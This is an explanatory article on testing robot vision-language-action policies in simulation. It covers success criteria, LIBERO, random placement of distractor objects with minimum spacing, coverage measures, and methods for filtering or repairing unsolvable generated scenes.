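# Testing robot foundation policies with distractor objects and randomised layouts

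## What robot foundation policies do and how they are scored

A robot foundation policy is a large pretrained neural network that controls a robot across many tasks. In robotics, a "policy" is anything that maps what a robot observes to what it does next. A robot foundation policy takes camera images and a written instruction as input and outputs movements. For example, given a picture of a table and the words "put eggplant into pot", it should produce the arm motions that carry the eggplant to the pot. The most common kind is the vision-language-action model, or VLA.

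Researchers often score these policies in simulation by running a task many times and counting successes. Many policies succeed more than 90% of the time on the best-known simulated tasks. Other tests keep the task the same but change the scene by adding objects the task does not need, moving the object the robot has to pick up, or packing everything closer together. Success rates in these tests are often far lower, and interpreting them requires knowing what the policy does at each moment and exactly what counts as a success.

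### One control loop

*VLATest* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a study of seven VLAs in automatically generated scenes, describes the loop that most such models share. The network splits the instruction and the current camera image into tokens, the small units that a transformer (the type of network behind chatbots) processes. It uses these to predict action tokens, which a final layer turns into numerical commands that the robot can execute. The robot moves, the camera takes a new picture, and the network runs again with that picture added to its input. The loop repeats until the robot completes the task or runs out of steps.

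For an arm with a simple gripper, one action is usually seven numbers. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *CogACT*, write it as

a = [Δx, Δy, Δz, Δφ, Δθ, Δψ, g]

where the first three numbers shift the gripper along each axis, the next three rotate it, and g is 0 or 1 and sets the gripper open or closed. Apart from g, these are all small changes relative to where the gripper is now. No single action contains the location of the object to be grasped. Whether the gripper arrives at the right can or at the one beside it depends on the sum of many small steps.

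OpenVLA, an open-source VLA with 7 billion parameters, uses a language model to produce such numbers. For each of the seven numbers, *OpenVLA* (2024) divides the range between the 1st and 99th percentiles of the training data into 256 equal bins. It replaces the 256 least-used tokens in the model's vocabulary with these bins, so the model outputs a movement the same way it outputs a word. If the training movements along one axis ran from −2 cm to +2 cm per step, each bin would be about 0.16 mm wide. The model was trained on 970,000 recorded robot demonstrations to predict the demonstrated action. This objective does not specify which features of the picture the network should use to make that prediction.

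Policies differ in how much past information they receive. In Wang and colleagues' general scheme, the input includes earlier images and actions. OpenVLA receives only the current image, as *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (2025) notes, so it has no record of where an object was before the arm hid it.

Policies also differ in how often they receive a new image. CogACT predicts the current action and 15 future ones together, which Li and colleagues found makes the motion smoother and raises success. The robot can then execute several actions from one prediction before the network receives a new image. In *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties*, Ide, Nishizawa and colleagues (2026) ran ten VLAs at their default settings, and the robot executed 7 to 50 actions per prediction, depending on the model. Their simulator executes 20 actions a second, so the robot moved for 0.35 to 2.5 seconds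 without a new image. If the gripper nudges something in that time, the policy cannot react until the next image.

Even in easy scenes, a policy's success rate can depend on how many actions it executes per image, so the rate applies only to the settings tested. On one standard set of tasks, π0.5 succeeded in 85.7% of episodes when it executed fifty actions per image and in 98.2% when it executed ten. X-VLA's success rate hardly changed, at 99.0% with thirty actions and 97.8% with ten.

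### Kinds of policy

A VLA starts from a vision-language model, a network trained on web images and text, and learns to output actions through further training on robot data. OpenVLA and CogACT are both VLAs. Unlike OpenVLA, CogACT has a separate action module. Its vision-language part condenses the image and instruction into one internal signal, which the action module turns into continuous movements without bins. π0 and π0.5, from the company Physical Intelligence, also produce continuous movements, and π0.5 extends π0 by training on a wider mix of data sources. MolmoAct2 is a VLA released with its weights, code and training data (Fang, Duan and colleagues, 2026, *MolmoAct2*). One variant estimates depth in the image before it acts, and saves time by updating the estimate only for the parts of the scene that have changed.

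A world-action model predicts the next stretch of video along with the robot's actions. *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (Ye, Ge and colleagues, 2026) introduces DreamZero, the world-action model that appears most often in this literature, which is built on a video-generation model with 14 billion parameters. After the robot moves, real camera frames replace the predicted ones, which keeps errors in the video from accumulating. The argument for this design is that video contains information about how objects move, which the still images used to pretrain most VLAs lack.

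A modular planner divides the work among separate programs. One example, TiPToP (Shen, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), builds a three-dimensional model of the scene from one pair of stereo images. A planning program then searches for a complete sequence of grasps and collision-free movements, and a controller executes the plan without using new images. By contrast, the version of π0.5 that Shen and colleagues compared it with operates at 15 steps a second and continues to take in new images. TiPToP contains pretrained networks but is not a foundation policy in the sense used above. It is a useful comparison because its developers can trace a failure to perception, planning or execution, which is hard to do with a single network.

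Many policies output the seven-number action, but not all do. In *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense*, Guru, Argus and colleagues (2026) tested versions of π0, π0.5, MolmoAct2 and DreamZero that instead output target positions for the arm's joints. The loop is otherwise the same.

### How a simulator decides that an episode succeeded

An episode (some papers say "rollout") is one attempt at a task from a given starting scene. The success rate is the share of episodes in which the robot meets the task's success condition.

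A target is an object that the instruction requires the robot to move, or to place something on, in or near. In "put the apple on the plate", the apple and the plate are both targets. A distractor is an object that the task does not need, such as a soft-drink can next to the plate. Wang and colleagues call it a "confounding object". The layout is the position and orientation of every object at the start of the episode.

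When a policy is tested on a real robot, a person has to watch and label the outcome. A simulator already holds the coordinates of every object, so a short program can judge the outcome instead. To pass the "pick up an object" task in VLATest, the robot must grasp the correct object and lift it at least 0.02 metres for five consecutive frames. Requiring five frames rules out cases where the object leaves the table but immediately slips out of the gripper. In the other tasks, an object moved "near" another must end within 0.05 metres of it, one put "on" another must rest there stably, and one put "into" another must lie completely inside.

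The definition of success greatly affects the measured success rate. Wang and colleagues tested seven models, each across 1,000 generated pick-up scenes, and recorded intermediate stages as well as full success. On average, the models grasped the target in 23.3% of episodes and lifted it in 15.7%, but met the full success condition in fewer than 13%. Counting grasps as successes would have almost doubled the success rate for the same behaviour.

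Other benchmarks check for success differently. In *LIBERO*, a simulated benchmark by Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), each task's goal is a set of logical statements such as On(A, B), In(A, B) or Open(X), and the episode ends when all of them are true. Guru and colleagues count a pick-up as successful when the target has risen and the gripper is touching it. For packing tasks, they use a contact test, and if that fails, they cast rays sideways from the object and check that they all hit the box.

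Every check also has a time limit. Guru and colleagues allow 300 steps for a pick-up, or about 20 seconds. For LIBERO's object tasks, Hugging Face's *LIBERO-plus* documentation lists a limit of 280 steps, while *MiniWAM* (2026) allows 400. At 20 steps a second, these two limits are 14 and 20 seconds, so a slow policy could fail under the shorter limit but pass under the longer one.

Under all of these pick-up rules, a robot can knock over a neighbouring object on the way and still pass. This hardly matters with one can on an empty table, but in a crowded scene a "success" may include a good deal of damage.

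### LIBERO's standard evaluation

LIBERO is the benchmark that VLA papers report most often, although Liu and colleagues built it to study lifelong learning, in which a robot must learn tasks one after another without forgetting the earlier ones. They created 130 tasks and had people record 50 demonstrations of each by remote control.

VLA researchers mostly use four LIBERO suites of ten tasks each. In LIBERO-Spatial, the robot has to pick the right bowl from two identical ones by its location. In LIBERO-Object, the target object is different in each task. LIBERO-Goal keeps the scene the same and varies what the robot should do, and LIBERO-Long has tasks with more steps. A full run, as in *MiniWAM*, has 50 episodes per task, or 2,000 in total, and each episode of a task starts from its own saved scene.

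The policies that score well have usually trained on demonstrations of these same tasks. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, put the consequence formally. They describe a task by its instruction l, its visual surroundings W, its set of objects O, the starting arrangement of those objects R₀, and the success condition G. Between training and test in LIBERO,

l′ = l, W′ = W, O′ = O, G′ = G, and R₀′ ≈ R₀.

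Only the starting arrangement differs, and only slightly. Ide and colleagues found that in six of LIBERO-Object's ten tasks, the object to be picked up is in the same place in all 50 saved scenes. In the other four, its position varies by at most 1.9 cm. All these positions are within 4.8 mm of the object's starting position in at least one training demonstration.

Under these conditions, six of the ten models listed in *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) score above 90%. π0 reached 94.2%, the original OpenVLA 76.5%, and a later version, OpenVLA-OFT, 97.1%. OpenVLA-OFT outputs continuous numbers instead of bins, one of several changes that *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) describes.

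A score of 97% over 2,000 episodes has a sampling error of less than one percentage point either way, so it is a precise estimate of how the policy performs from LIBERO's own starting scenes. It is weak evidence about other starting scenes, and several high-scoring policies fail almost completely when the target starts somewhere else.

### Changes of layout and changes of appearance

A perturbation is a deliberate change to a test scene that leaves the task the same. VLATest can vary ten things: the type, position and orientation of both the targets and the distractors; the number of distractors; the brightness of the light; and the position and orientation of the camera. Wang and colleagues reworded the instructions in a separate experiment. LIBERO-Plus groups its perturbations into seven kinds, including camera viewpoint, lighting, background texture, image noise and the arm's starting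 pose.

Three of the possible changes concern the objects themselves: adding distractors, moving the target, and altering the spacing between objects. Unlike changes to lighting, camera or wording, these can require the robot to move differently. If only the lighting changes, the arm movement that worked before will still work, but if the target moves 10 cm, that movement will miss it. An added distractor may block the old movement, or it may leave the movement valid but give the policy a second plausible object to reach for. Tighter spacing makes both problems worse because objects begin to hide one another in the image and the gripper has less room. Scene generators therefore often set a minimum spacing between objects.

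An average score over all seven kinds of perturbation does not show how well a policy copes with a crowded table, because it also includes failures caused by other changes, such as a new camera angle. A policy that had stored one movement per task could, in principle, pass every lighting test and fail every test with a moved target. π0's movements do depend on the image. In the results of Fei and colleagues, its success rate fell from 94.2% to 79.6% when the lighting changed and to 15.8% when the camera moved.

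In LIBERO-Plus, the category "objects layout" covers both added distractors and displaced targets. Fei and colleagues also tested the two separately. For several models, including π0, added distractors lowered success only slightly, while displaced targets lowered it a great deal.

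## Placing objects at random with a minimum distance between them

To test a policy with distractors or moved targets, researchers need thousands of layouts, too many to arrange by hand. They write programs that pick objects and positions at random and reject positions too close to another object. VLATest was one of the earliest frameworks to do this for VLAs, and others still build on it. *VLAMotor* (2026), for example, uses VLATest to generate a first pool of candidate tests, then selects from it.

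### VLATest's algorithm

The program needs a database of objects, a task, the number of targets and distractors, and a minimum spacing, which Wang and colleagues call safe_dist. Two switches control whether it also changes the lighting and the camera. It builds a scene in five steps:

1. Shuffle the object database.
2. Take the next object from the shuffled list as a target. Draw a random position and orientation for it, at least the minimum spacing away from any target already on the table. Repeat until the task has all its targets.
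3. Check that the targets suit the task. "Put the apple on the ball" fails this check, and the program draws new targets.
4. Take the next object as a distractor and draw its position and orientation the same way, now keeping the minimum spacing from all targets and all earlier distractors. Repeat for each distractor.
5. If the switches are on, multiply the brightness by a random factor, and shift and turn the camera slightly.

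The program removes each object from the list after selecting it, so no object appears twice in a scene. Similar objects, such as a Coke can and a Pepsi can, are separate entries, so they may still appear together. The default database has 18 objects, and a second one, for testing policies on objects they did not see in training, has 56.

The printed pseudocode almost certainly contains a misprint that would affect any reimplementation based on it. The line that records a new distractor sets the list of distractors to the targets plus the newest distractor. This would erase all earlier distractors, but the experiments include scenes with four. The same line appears in the first version of the study, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), *Towards Testing and Evaluating Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation*.

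For the main experiment, Wang and colleagues generated 1,000 scenes for each of four tasks, with 0 to 3 distractors and a minimum spacing of 0.15 m. Picking up an object requires one target and the other three tasks require two, so each scene has one to five objects. They also generated a second set with 100 scenes per task for each fixed number of distractors from 0 to 4. A third set repeats the main experiment with the unfamiliar objects.

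These three sets contain 10,000 layouts in total. The study's total of 18,604 scenes also includes 8,604 that reuse a layout from the main experiment with different lighting or a different camera position. Wang and colleagues released the generated scenes as data files with their code, so other laboratories can run their policies on exactly the same layouts.

It is unclear from the published description what the program does when a random position is too close to another object. The pseudocode calls the position sampler once per object and passes it the objects already placed, which suggests that the program redraws only the new object's position. It is also unclear whether the 0.15 m is measured between the objects' centres or their surfaces. The calculations below assume centres, which is the simpler reading because the program stores each position as a single point.

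### How much a minimum spacing excludes

Suppose k objects already stand on a table of area A, and the program draws the next position uniformly at random. The position is too close if it lies within the minimum spacing d of an existing centre. In other words, it must not fall inside any of k discs of radius d, each with area πd². The discs may overlap one another or extend past the edge of the table, so together they cover at most kπd² of it. Therefore

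P(next position accepted) ≥ 1 − kπd²/A.

The probability that n random positions all satisfy the rule is at least the product of these terms for k = 1 to n − 1. For a table of 0.8 × 0.6 m, this gives the following lower bounds:

| Objects already placed | Next position accepted, d = 0.15 m | Whole layout accepted so far, d = 0.15 m | Next position accepted, d = 0.05 m | Whole layout accepted so far, d = 0.05 m |
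|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 85% | 98% | 98% |
| 2 | 71% | 60% | 97% | 95% |
| 3 | 56% | 34% | 95% | 90% |
| 4 | 41% | 14% | 93% | 85% |

A random layout of five objects therefore meets a minimum distance of 0.15 m at least 14% of the time, and a minimum of 0.05 m at least 85% of the time.

The 14% is pessimistic because objects near the edge block less of the table. For two random points on an a × b rectangle, the exact probability that they lie within d of each other (when d is no longer than the shorter side) is

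p = [πabd² − (4/3)(a + b)d³ + d⁴/2] / (ab)².

With d = 0.15 m on the same table, p is 12.1%, compared with 14.7% from the simple bound. Five objects form ten pairs, so if the pairs were independent, the layout would pass with probability (1 − 0.121)¹⁰, or 28%. The pairs are not quite independent, and the true probability is close to 25%.

Enforcing the minimum distance takes little extra computation. Redrawing one object at a time takes fewer than eight draws on average to place five objects at least 0.15 m apart, and restarting the whole scene after every conflict takes at most about 36. Either method takes a tiny fraction of a second, while one simulated episode in VLATest takes about 20 seconds. Which layouts the rule removes, and how it changes the frequency of the rest, matter more than the computation.

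Both effects are stronger on a smaller table. VLATest extends the simulator SimplerEnv, and *FATE-VLA* (Kanwal, Valle and colleagues, 2026) gives SimplerEnv's working area as 0.45 × 0.40 m. If VLATest draws positions from the same area, two random positions conflict 28% of the time, and well over 90% of random five-object layouts fail.

Placing one object at a time can also get stuck there. If the first four objects land at the centres of the area's four quarters, they are at least 20 cm apart, but almost every other point in the area is within 15 cm of one of them. That leaves almost no room for a fifth object, although a regular grid of twelve would fit. A generator needs a rule for such cases, such as restarting the scene after a fixed number of failed draws.

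### Redrawing one object or the whole scene

Both methods produce only layouts that satisfy the spacing rule, but they differ in how often they produce each one. For example, suppose a shelf has four slots in a row, and a target and one distractor can't be in the same slot or in neighbouring slots. The objects can then occupy slots 1 and 3, 1 and 4, or 2 and 4.

If the program redraws both objects after every conflict, each of the three combinations comes up a third of the time. If it places the target first and redraws only the distractor, the combinations are no longer equally likely. When the target is in slot 2, the distractor can only go in slot 4, but when the target is in slot 1, the distractor can go in slot 3 or 4. As a result, slots 1 and 4 come up together only a quarter of the time, and the other two combinations come up three-eighths of the time each.

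The same happens on a table. Redrawing the whole scene makes all permitted layouts equally likely. When the program places one object at a time, the probability density of a layout is

1/(F₀ × F₁ × … × Fₙ₋₁),

where Fₖ is the area still available after k objects. Layouts in which the early objects block a lot of space therefore come up more often than they would if the program redrew the whole scene.

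For testing policies, the main consequence is that the placement method affects where the target tends to appear. On the shelf, a target placed first is equally likely to be in any of the four slots. With whole-scene redrawing, it is twice as likely to be in an end slot as in a middle slot, because a target at the end leaves more room for the distractor, so fewer of those layouts are rejected. On the 0.8 × 0.6 m table with four distractors and 0.15 m spacing, whole-scene redrawing would put the target in a given patch at the corner more than 1.5 times as often as in an equal patch in the middle. This bias towards the edges grows with the number of distractors.

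That could distort an experiment on the effect of distractors. A robot arm may find objects near the edge of its working area harder to reach, or the policy may have seen fewer objects there in training. Success could then fall as distractors are added because the target is more often near the edge. VLATest places the first target before any other object, so the number of distractors does not affect how its position is distributed, as long as the program does not restart scenes that get stuck. The positions of the second target and the distractors do depend on earlier objects, since each must fit into the space those objects leave.

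*SkillWeaver* (2026), which generates training scenes, combines the two methods. Its program places all the objects, then redraws only those that collide, repeating until no collisions remain. It can produce tens of thousands of scenes in half an hour. The resulting layouts follow a different distribution from either method's, so two benchmarks that place objects differently can use the same table, objects and minimum spacing and still test policies on a different mix of layouts.

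### Other ways to place distractors

Some generators base the minimum distance on the size of each object, rather than using the same distance for a spoon and a cereal box. In *ManiTwin* (2026), every object in the library has a collision radius, the radius of the circle it needs on the table. Two objects cannot overlap if their centres are further apart than the sum of their radii. Small objects can stand close together, but a circle wastes space around long ones. A spoon 20 cm long needs a radius of at least 10 cm, which keeps other objects away from its sides as well as its ends.

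SkillWeaver fits a box around each object and rotates the box with the object. Two boxes are apart if their projections onto some line do not overlap, so the program searches for such a line. This allows a cup to stand right beside a spoon.

How a generator's spacing compares with others also depends on whether it measures between objects' centres or their surfaces. *RoboPRO* (2026), a benchmark that places obstacles in the robot's path, keeps objects 5 cm apart to prevent overlap. Its obstacles include tissue boxes, which are wider than 5 cm, so the rule can prevent overlap only if it refers to the gap between surfaces. Two soft-drink cans, each about 6.6 cm wide, would then have their centres at least 11.6 cm apart. If VLATest measures its 15 cm minimum between centres, the two rules differ by about 3.4 cm for these cans, rather than the 10 cm their stated distances suggest.

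Generators also differ in which objects they allow as distractors. RoboTwin 2.0 (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a system for generating two-armed robot tasks, draws its clutter from a library of 731 objects in 147 categories. It uses stored object volumes to avoid collisions, and it excludes any distractor that looks like a task object or is similar in meaning, so that the instruction stays unambiguous during training. As a result, a policy that handles RoboTwin's clutter well may still confuse a Pepsi can with a Coke can, a mistake that VLATest's scenes can reveal.

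For LIBERO-Plus, Fei and colleagues edited the text files that list the objects in each existing LIBERO task, adding distractors from a set of 416 that the policies had not seen. In separate variants, they changed the target's position and orientation but preserved any relation mentioned in the instruction. If the robot must pick up "the black bowl next to the cookie box", the bowl stays next to the cookie box. Scattering every object independently, as VLATest does, would often make such a description false.

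Fei and colleagues then removed the variants that all or nearly all of their baseline models solved, and balanced the rest across types of change. Of the 10,030 test tasks that remained, 1,525 concern the layout. The remaining tasks are harder on average than the ones the program first generated, so models will generally fail on them more often than on randomly edited LIBERO scenes.

The area in which each object may be placed also affects whether a policy has to recognise it. *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding* (2026) compares placement rules for up to five household objects on a simulated table. Under the milder rules, each object moves a little around its own fixed spot and rarely enters another object's region, so a policy can learn to find it by location without recognising it. When every object can appear anywhere on the table, location no longer identifies the object. VLATest places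 objects this way, so a policy cannot pass its tests by going to a particular can's usual position.

MolmoSpaces-CommonSense has no minimum spacing and puts the clutter around the target on purpose. Guru and colleagues take graspable objects from a simulated room and move them to within a set radius of the target. They describe each new position by a distance r from the target, an angle θ around it, and a polar angle φ measured from the vertical:

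x = r sin φ cos θ, y = r sin φ sin θ, z = r cos φ.

The polar angle φ determines where the clutter ends up. For example, with r = 15 cm and φ = 80°, an object starts about 15 cm to the side of the target and less than 3 cm above it, so it ends up next to the target. With φ = 20°, it starts 14 cm above the target and 5 cm to the side, and falls on top of it. Guru and colleagues use large angles to surround the target with clutter and small angles to cover it.

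The objects must not touch when they are placed. The program then runs the physics simulation until everything comes to rest, and objects can fall, lean on each other or roll away in the meantime. The final layout therefore depends partly on the physics, so the experimenters have to count afterwards how many distractors ended up near the target. However, this method produces piles and contacts that no rule about distances on a flat table could produce.

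*ClutterGen* (2024) also allows contact but controls the result more closely. It places objects one at a time in a chosen part of the table and requires the new object and all earlier ones to remain stable. The scene is complete only when every object has been placed stably.

### What a wide spacing leaves out

If two simulated objects overlap at the start, the physics engine pushes them apart, sometimes violently, which changes the layout before the robot has moved. Target objects must also start far enough apart that the task is not already complete. For example, "put A on B" is complete at the start if A already lies on B. In VLATest's "move near" task, the two targets must start further apart than the 5 cm that counts as success.

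Two cans 6.6 cm wide can stand side by side with their centres 6.6 cm apart, so preventing overlap does not require 15 cm between a distractor and the target. On the 0.8 × 0.6 m table, two random centres are within 6.6 cm of each other 2.6% of the time and within 15 cm 12.1% of the time, so most of the pairs that the 15 cm rule rejects are physically possible. For five cans, again treating the pairs as independent, the rule removes roughly two-thirds of the physically possible layouts.

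Touching objects are the most obvious omission. With centres at least 15 cm apart, the gap between two cans is at least 8.4 cm, wide enough for a gripper finger. The policy never has to choose an approach direction that avoids a neighbour or pull one can out of a group. Piles are also missing, because an object resting on another has almost no horizontal distance from it.

Spacing also limits how much one object can hide another, though it does not prevent it. Suppose the camera looks down at 45° at two 12 cm tall cans, one directly behind the other. With a gap of 8.4 cm, the nearer one hides the lowest 3.6 cm of the one behind. If they touch, the camera sees little more than the lid of the one behind. With a lower camera, cans hide one another at greater distances.

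Recordings of real robots suggest that target objects often have other objects close by. Guru and colleagues had an AI model annotate 396 random episodes from DROID, a large dataset of robot demonstrations. In 86% of them, at least one other object was within 1.5 target-widths of the target in the image. For a can this is about 10 cm, a distance that VLATest's rule largely excludes.

The wide spacing is still defensible as a deliberate simplification, since Wang and colleagues wanted tests that do not require movements the policies never made in training. If every object has free space around it, a robot that picks up the wrong can has probably misidentified it, because nothing blocked its way to the right one. In dense clutter, the same failure could also come from an obstacle or a target hidden from the camera. Widely spaced scenes are therefore useful for studying recognition, but a success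 rate measured in them probably overstates how well the policy would do on a crowded table.

### Covering positions and covering layouts

After generating scenes, the researchers need some way to judge whether they have enough. Wang and colleagues adapted a measure called trajectory coverage from tests of self-driving cars. Despite the name, their version does not follow the robot's movements. It divides the table into regions and counts how many of them have contained a target in at least one scene. Kanwal and colleagues write it as

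TC = |P_visited| / |P|,

where P is the set of all regions and P_visited is the set that the tests have used.

VLATest covered 9% to 10% of the regions with 10 scenes per task, 62% to 66% with 100, and all of them in every task with 1,000. Wang and colleagues concluded that their scenes were sufficient. They acknowledged that this coverage measure may not be the best one, but called it a pragmatic choice because there was no established alternative.

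These numbers are almost exactly what pure chance would give. If a table has m equal regions and targets land on it at random, the expected coverage after n scenes is

1 − (1 − 1/m)ⁿ.

For m = 100, this comes to 10% after 10 scenes, 63% after 100 and more than 99.9% after 1,000. The reported coverage thus fits a grid of about 100 regions and depends on little besides the number of scenes. Any program that scattered targets evenly would reach the same coverage, even if it put every distractor in the same corner or used none.

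Covering layouts takes far more scenes. With 100 regions, there are 9,900 ways to put a target and one distractor in different regions. A scene with three distractors contains three of these combinations, so 1,000 scenes can cover at most 3,000 of the 9,900, or 30%. Five different objects can be arranged in about 9 billion ways. The spacing rule removes many of these arrangements, but the choice of objects and their orientations multiplies the number that remain, so no test could cover more than a tiny fraction of them.

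If the purpose of a test is to estimate a policy's average success rate over the layouts that a program generates, a random sample of those layouts is enough. With 1,000 random scenes and a success rate near 13%, the standard error is about one percentage point, however many layouts are possible.

Random sampling is much weaker at finding rare failures. Suppose a policy always fails in one kind of arrangement, which makes up one in every thousand layouts. A test with 1,000 random scenes has a 37% chance of missing that arrangement. If it does appear, it will probably appear only once or twice, which is too few times to notice a pattern. Kanwal and colleagues argue that VLA failures are often sparse and concentrated in particular regions, and they use the results of earlier episodes to choose the next layouts to test.

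## Checking that a generated scene can be solved and judged

A failed episode counts against a policy only if the task was possible and the instruction was clear. If a share u of the test scenes is impossible, a policy that succeeds in a share s of the possible ones has a measured success rate of

(1 − u) × s.

If u, the share of scenes that are unsolvable, is constant, every policy's score falls by the same proportion. But u may grow with the number of distractors, which is a bigger problem. Suppose a policy succeeds in 60% of solvable scenes, however many distractors they contain. If 2% of scenes with no distractors are unsolvable and 20% of scenes with ten distractors are, the measured success rate falls from 59% to 48%, and the drop looks like a weakness of the policy.

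### Rules about objects and instructions

For the "put on" and "put into" tasks, VLATest rejects unsuitable targets, such as a Coke can for an apple, using a list that Wang and colleagues wrote by hand. The default database of 18 objects gives 306 ordered pairs, few enough to check by hand, but RoboTwin 2.0's library of 731 objects would give more than 530,000. The list also covers only which objects are in the scene, so a suitable target out of the arm's reach would pass.

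Moving an object can make the instruction inaccurate, so Fei and colleagues preserve the relations that the instruction mentions. Without this rule, a generator could move the bowl described as "next to the cookie box" and leave a second, identical bowl nearer the box. A policy that followed the instruction would then pick up the second bowl, and the success check would record a failure because it still refers to the first.

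Added objects can make an instruction ambiguous. *Distracted Robot* (Rasouli, Alban and colleagues, 2025) tested five VLAs in 6,000 simulated scenes, each with 1 to 12 distractors drawn from 61 household objects. It left out any distractor that would make the instruction ambiguous. For example, if the task is to put a carrot on a plate, a second plate would give the instruction two correct readings. It kept some objects that a policy might confuse with the target. In one scene, a robot that had to fetch a can of 7UP grasped a can of Spam instead. This was a real error because the instruction had only one correct reading.

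An instruction can also be clear but unnecessary for completing the task. Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026) found in *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?* that a small network with no language input scored at or near the best published results on LIBERO. The tasks are solvable and the success checks work, but a high score on LIBERO is weak evidence that a policy follows instructions.

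### Limits on hidden targets

Rasouli and colleagues also discarded scenes in which more than 50% of the target was hidden from the robot's default viewpoint, or in which the gripper could not grasp it. A simulator can measure the hidden share by rendering the target with and without the distractors and comparing how many of the target's pixels are visible.

A limit of 50% still allows a lot of crowding. In the earlier example, two soft-drink cans stand one directly behind the other, seen from 45° above. With a gap of 8.4 cm, the smallest that VLATest's spacing rule allows, the front can hides about 13% of the rear can's area in the image. It hides 50% only when the gap shrinks to about 2 cm.

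Much of the drop in success occurs well below this limit. Rasouli and colleagues found that success fell steeply until about 20% of the target was hidden, then roughly levelled off, although one policy, SpatialVLA, fell to zero at the highest level of occlusion. A benchmark's average success rate therefore depends on how many of its targets are slightly hidden, as well as on the cut-off.

The summary figures are harder to interpret. They give π0 a success rate of 34.6% in scenes without occlusion, 12.4% in scenes with it, and 47.0% overall. The first two numbers add up to the third, as they do for CogACT and, apart from rounding, for SpatialVLA. The first two therefore appear to be shares of all episodes rather than success rates within each group of scenes. If 26% of the scenes had a partly hidden target, π0 would have done about equally well in both groups. The results by degree of occlusion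 are better evidence that hidden targets cause failures.

### Keeping only scenes that a planner solves

For MolmoSpaces-CommonSense, Guru and colleagues ran a planning program in every generated scene and kept only the scenes where it succeeded. The planner uses the simulator's own data, including the exact position of every object. It selects a stored grasp for the target, works out the gripper poses needed to approach, grasp and, if necessary, place it, and then uses inverse kinematics to find the joint angles for each pose. In packing tasks, it picks up the clutter in the reverse of the order the generator placed it, so it starts at the top of a pile. Guru and colleagues point out that the planner's listed success rate of 100% is a direct result of discarding the scenes where it failed.

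If a scene passes the filter, at least one sequence of arm movements completes the task in the simulator. This rules out targets beyond the arm's reach, for example. Passing does not guarantee that a collision-free solution exists, because the planner does not avoid obstacles and may knock objects over. This matters for studies that count only collision-free successes.

A planner's success in a scene does not prove that the camera images contain enough information for a policy to solve it. In one task, two upside-down mugs hang above a surface with a ball under one of them. The mugs then drop, and the robot has to lift the one covering the ball. The robot cannot act for the first five seconds, and by then the ball is hidden. The planner can look up the ball's position, but a policy without memory cannot tell from the current images which mug to lift.

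None of the five policies tested on this task succeeded in more than 0.3% of episodes. Their inability to remember where the ball was explains only part of this result, because a separate grasping policy that lifted one of the two mugs at random succeeded in 17.3% of episodes. The grasping policy succeeded in 28.2% when a model with memory chose the mug.

The filter probably also shifts the mix of scenes toward those with less clutter. A planner that ignores obstacles is likely to fail more often in dense clutter, even when a more careful approach would work. Suppose it solves 90% of the solvable scenes with little clutter and 50% of those with a lot. If the solvable scenes were evenly split between the two groups, 64% of the scenes that pass the filter would have little clutter.

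A success by any policy that uses the same robot and camera images is stronger evidence that a scene is fair. In the tests by Rasouli and colleagues, the best policy succeeded in 48% of scenes, but at least one of the three main policies succeeded in about 67%, so at least that share was solvable from the information such policies receive. The remaining scenes may be impossible or just too hard for all three policies.

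LIBERO-Plus also has tasks that may be impossible. Fei and colleagues sorted its 10,030 tasks into five levels by how many of four models solved them. None of the models solved the tasks in Level 5, and the paper does not describe a planner check for the test tasks. The benchmark started with 14,000 candidates, and removing easy ones would have raised the share of impossible tasks, since none of those could have been removed for being too easy. If 280 of the candidates (2%) were impossible and all of them stayed in, they would make up 2.8% of the final set.

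Fei and colleagues checked their training scenes with added distractors by replaying the movements from an existing demonstration in the new scene and keeping only the runs that succeeded. A successful replay proves, without a planner, that the scene is solvable. However, it works only if the old movement still reaches the target, so it favours scenes in which the distractors are out of the way.

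### Repairing invalid scenes

Instead of discarding an invalid scene, a generator can change it until it is valid. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation*, do this in Q-DEG, a method that searches for scenes in which a policy often fails. Q-DEG describes a scene by a list of 25 numbers, θ, which includes the positions of the objects, the camera and the light. If a proposed scene breaks a rule, the program finds the valid scene θ* that minimises

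‖θ* − θ‖²,

the sum of the squared changes. If the instruction is "pick up bowl next to plate" and the proposal puts the two far apart, the repair moves them just close enough for the instruction to be true again.

The technique is called mixed-integer quadratic programming. It is "quadratic" because the program minimises squared changes, and "mixed-integer" because some variables can take only whole-number values, such as 0 for no and 1 for yes.

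A program that places two objects on a line needs a yes-or-no variable to keep them apart, but not to keep them close together. To keep them within 15 cm of each other, it requires both x₂ − x₁ ≤ 15 and x₁ − x₂ ≤ 15. To keep them at least 15 cm apart, it requires *either* x₂ − x₁ ≥ 15 *or* x₁ − x₂ ≥ 15, since both cannot be true at once. The valid layouts therefore form two separate groups, one for each order of the objects. For example, the positions (0, 20) and (20, 0) are both valid, but their midpoint, (10, 10), puts both objects in the same place. The yes-or-no variable, b, selects which order the program enforces.

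Suppose a shelf is 40 cm long and the proposal puts object 1 at 18 cm and object 2 at 24 cm. The repair program is:

- minimise (x₁ − 18)² + (x₂ − 24)²
- subject to x₂ − x₁ ≥ 15 − 55(1 − b)
- and x₁ − x₂ ≥ 15 − 55b
- with x₁ and x₂ between 0 and 40, and b equal to 0 or 1.

If b = 1, object 2 must be at least 15 cm to the right of object 1. The other condition becomes x₁ − x₂ ≥ −40, which is always true on a 40 cm shelf. If b = 0, the two objects swap roles. The number 55 is the smallest that makes the unwanted condition true everywhere on the shelf.

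With b = 1, the distance has to grow from 6 to 15 cm. Moving each object 4.5 cm, to 13.5 and 28.5 cm, gives the smallest sum of squared displacements, 2 × 4.5² = 40.5. Moving only one object by 9 cm would give 81. With b = 0, the objects have to swap sides, so each moves 10.5 cm and the sum is 220.5. The program therefore sets b = 1.

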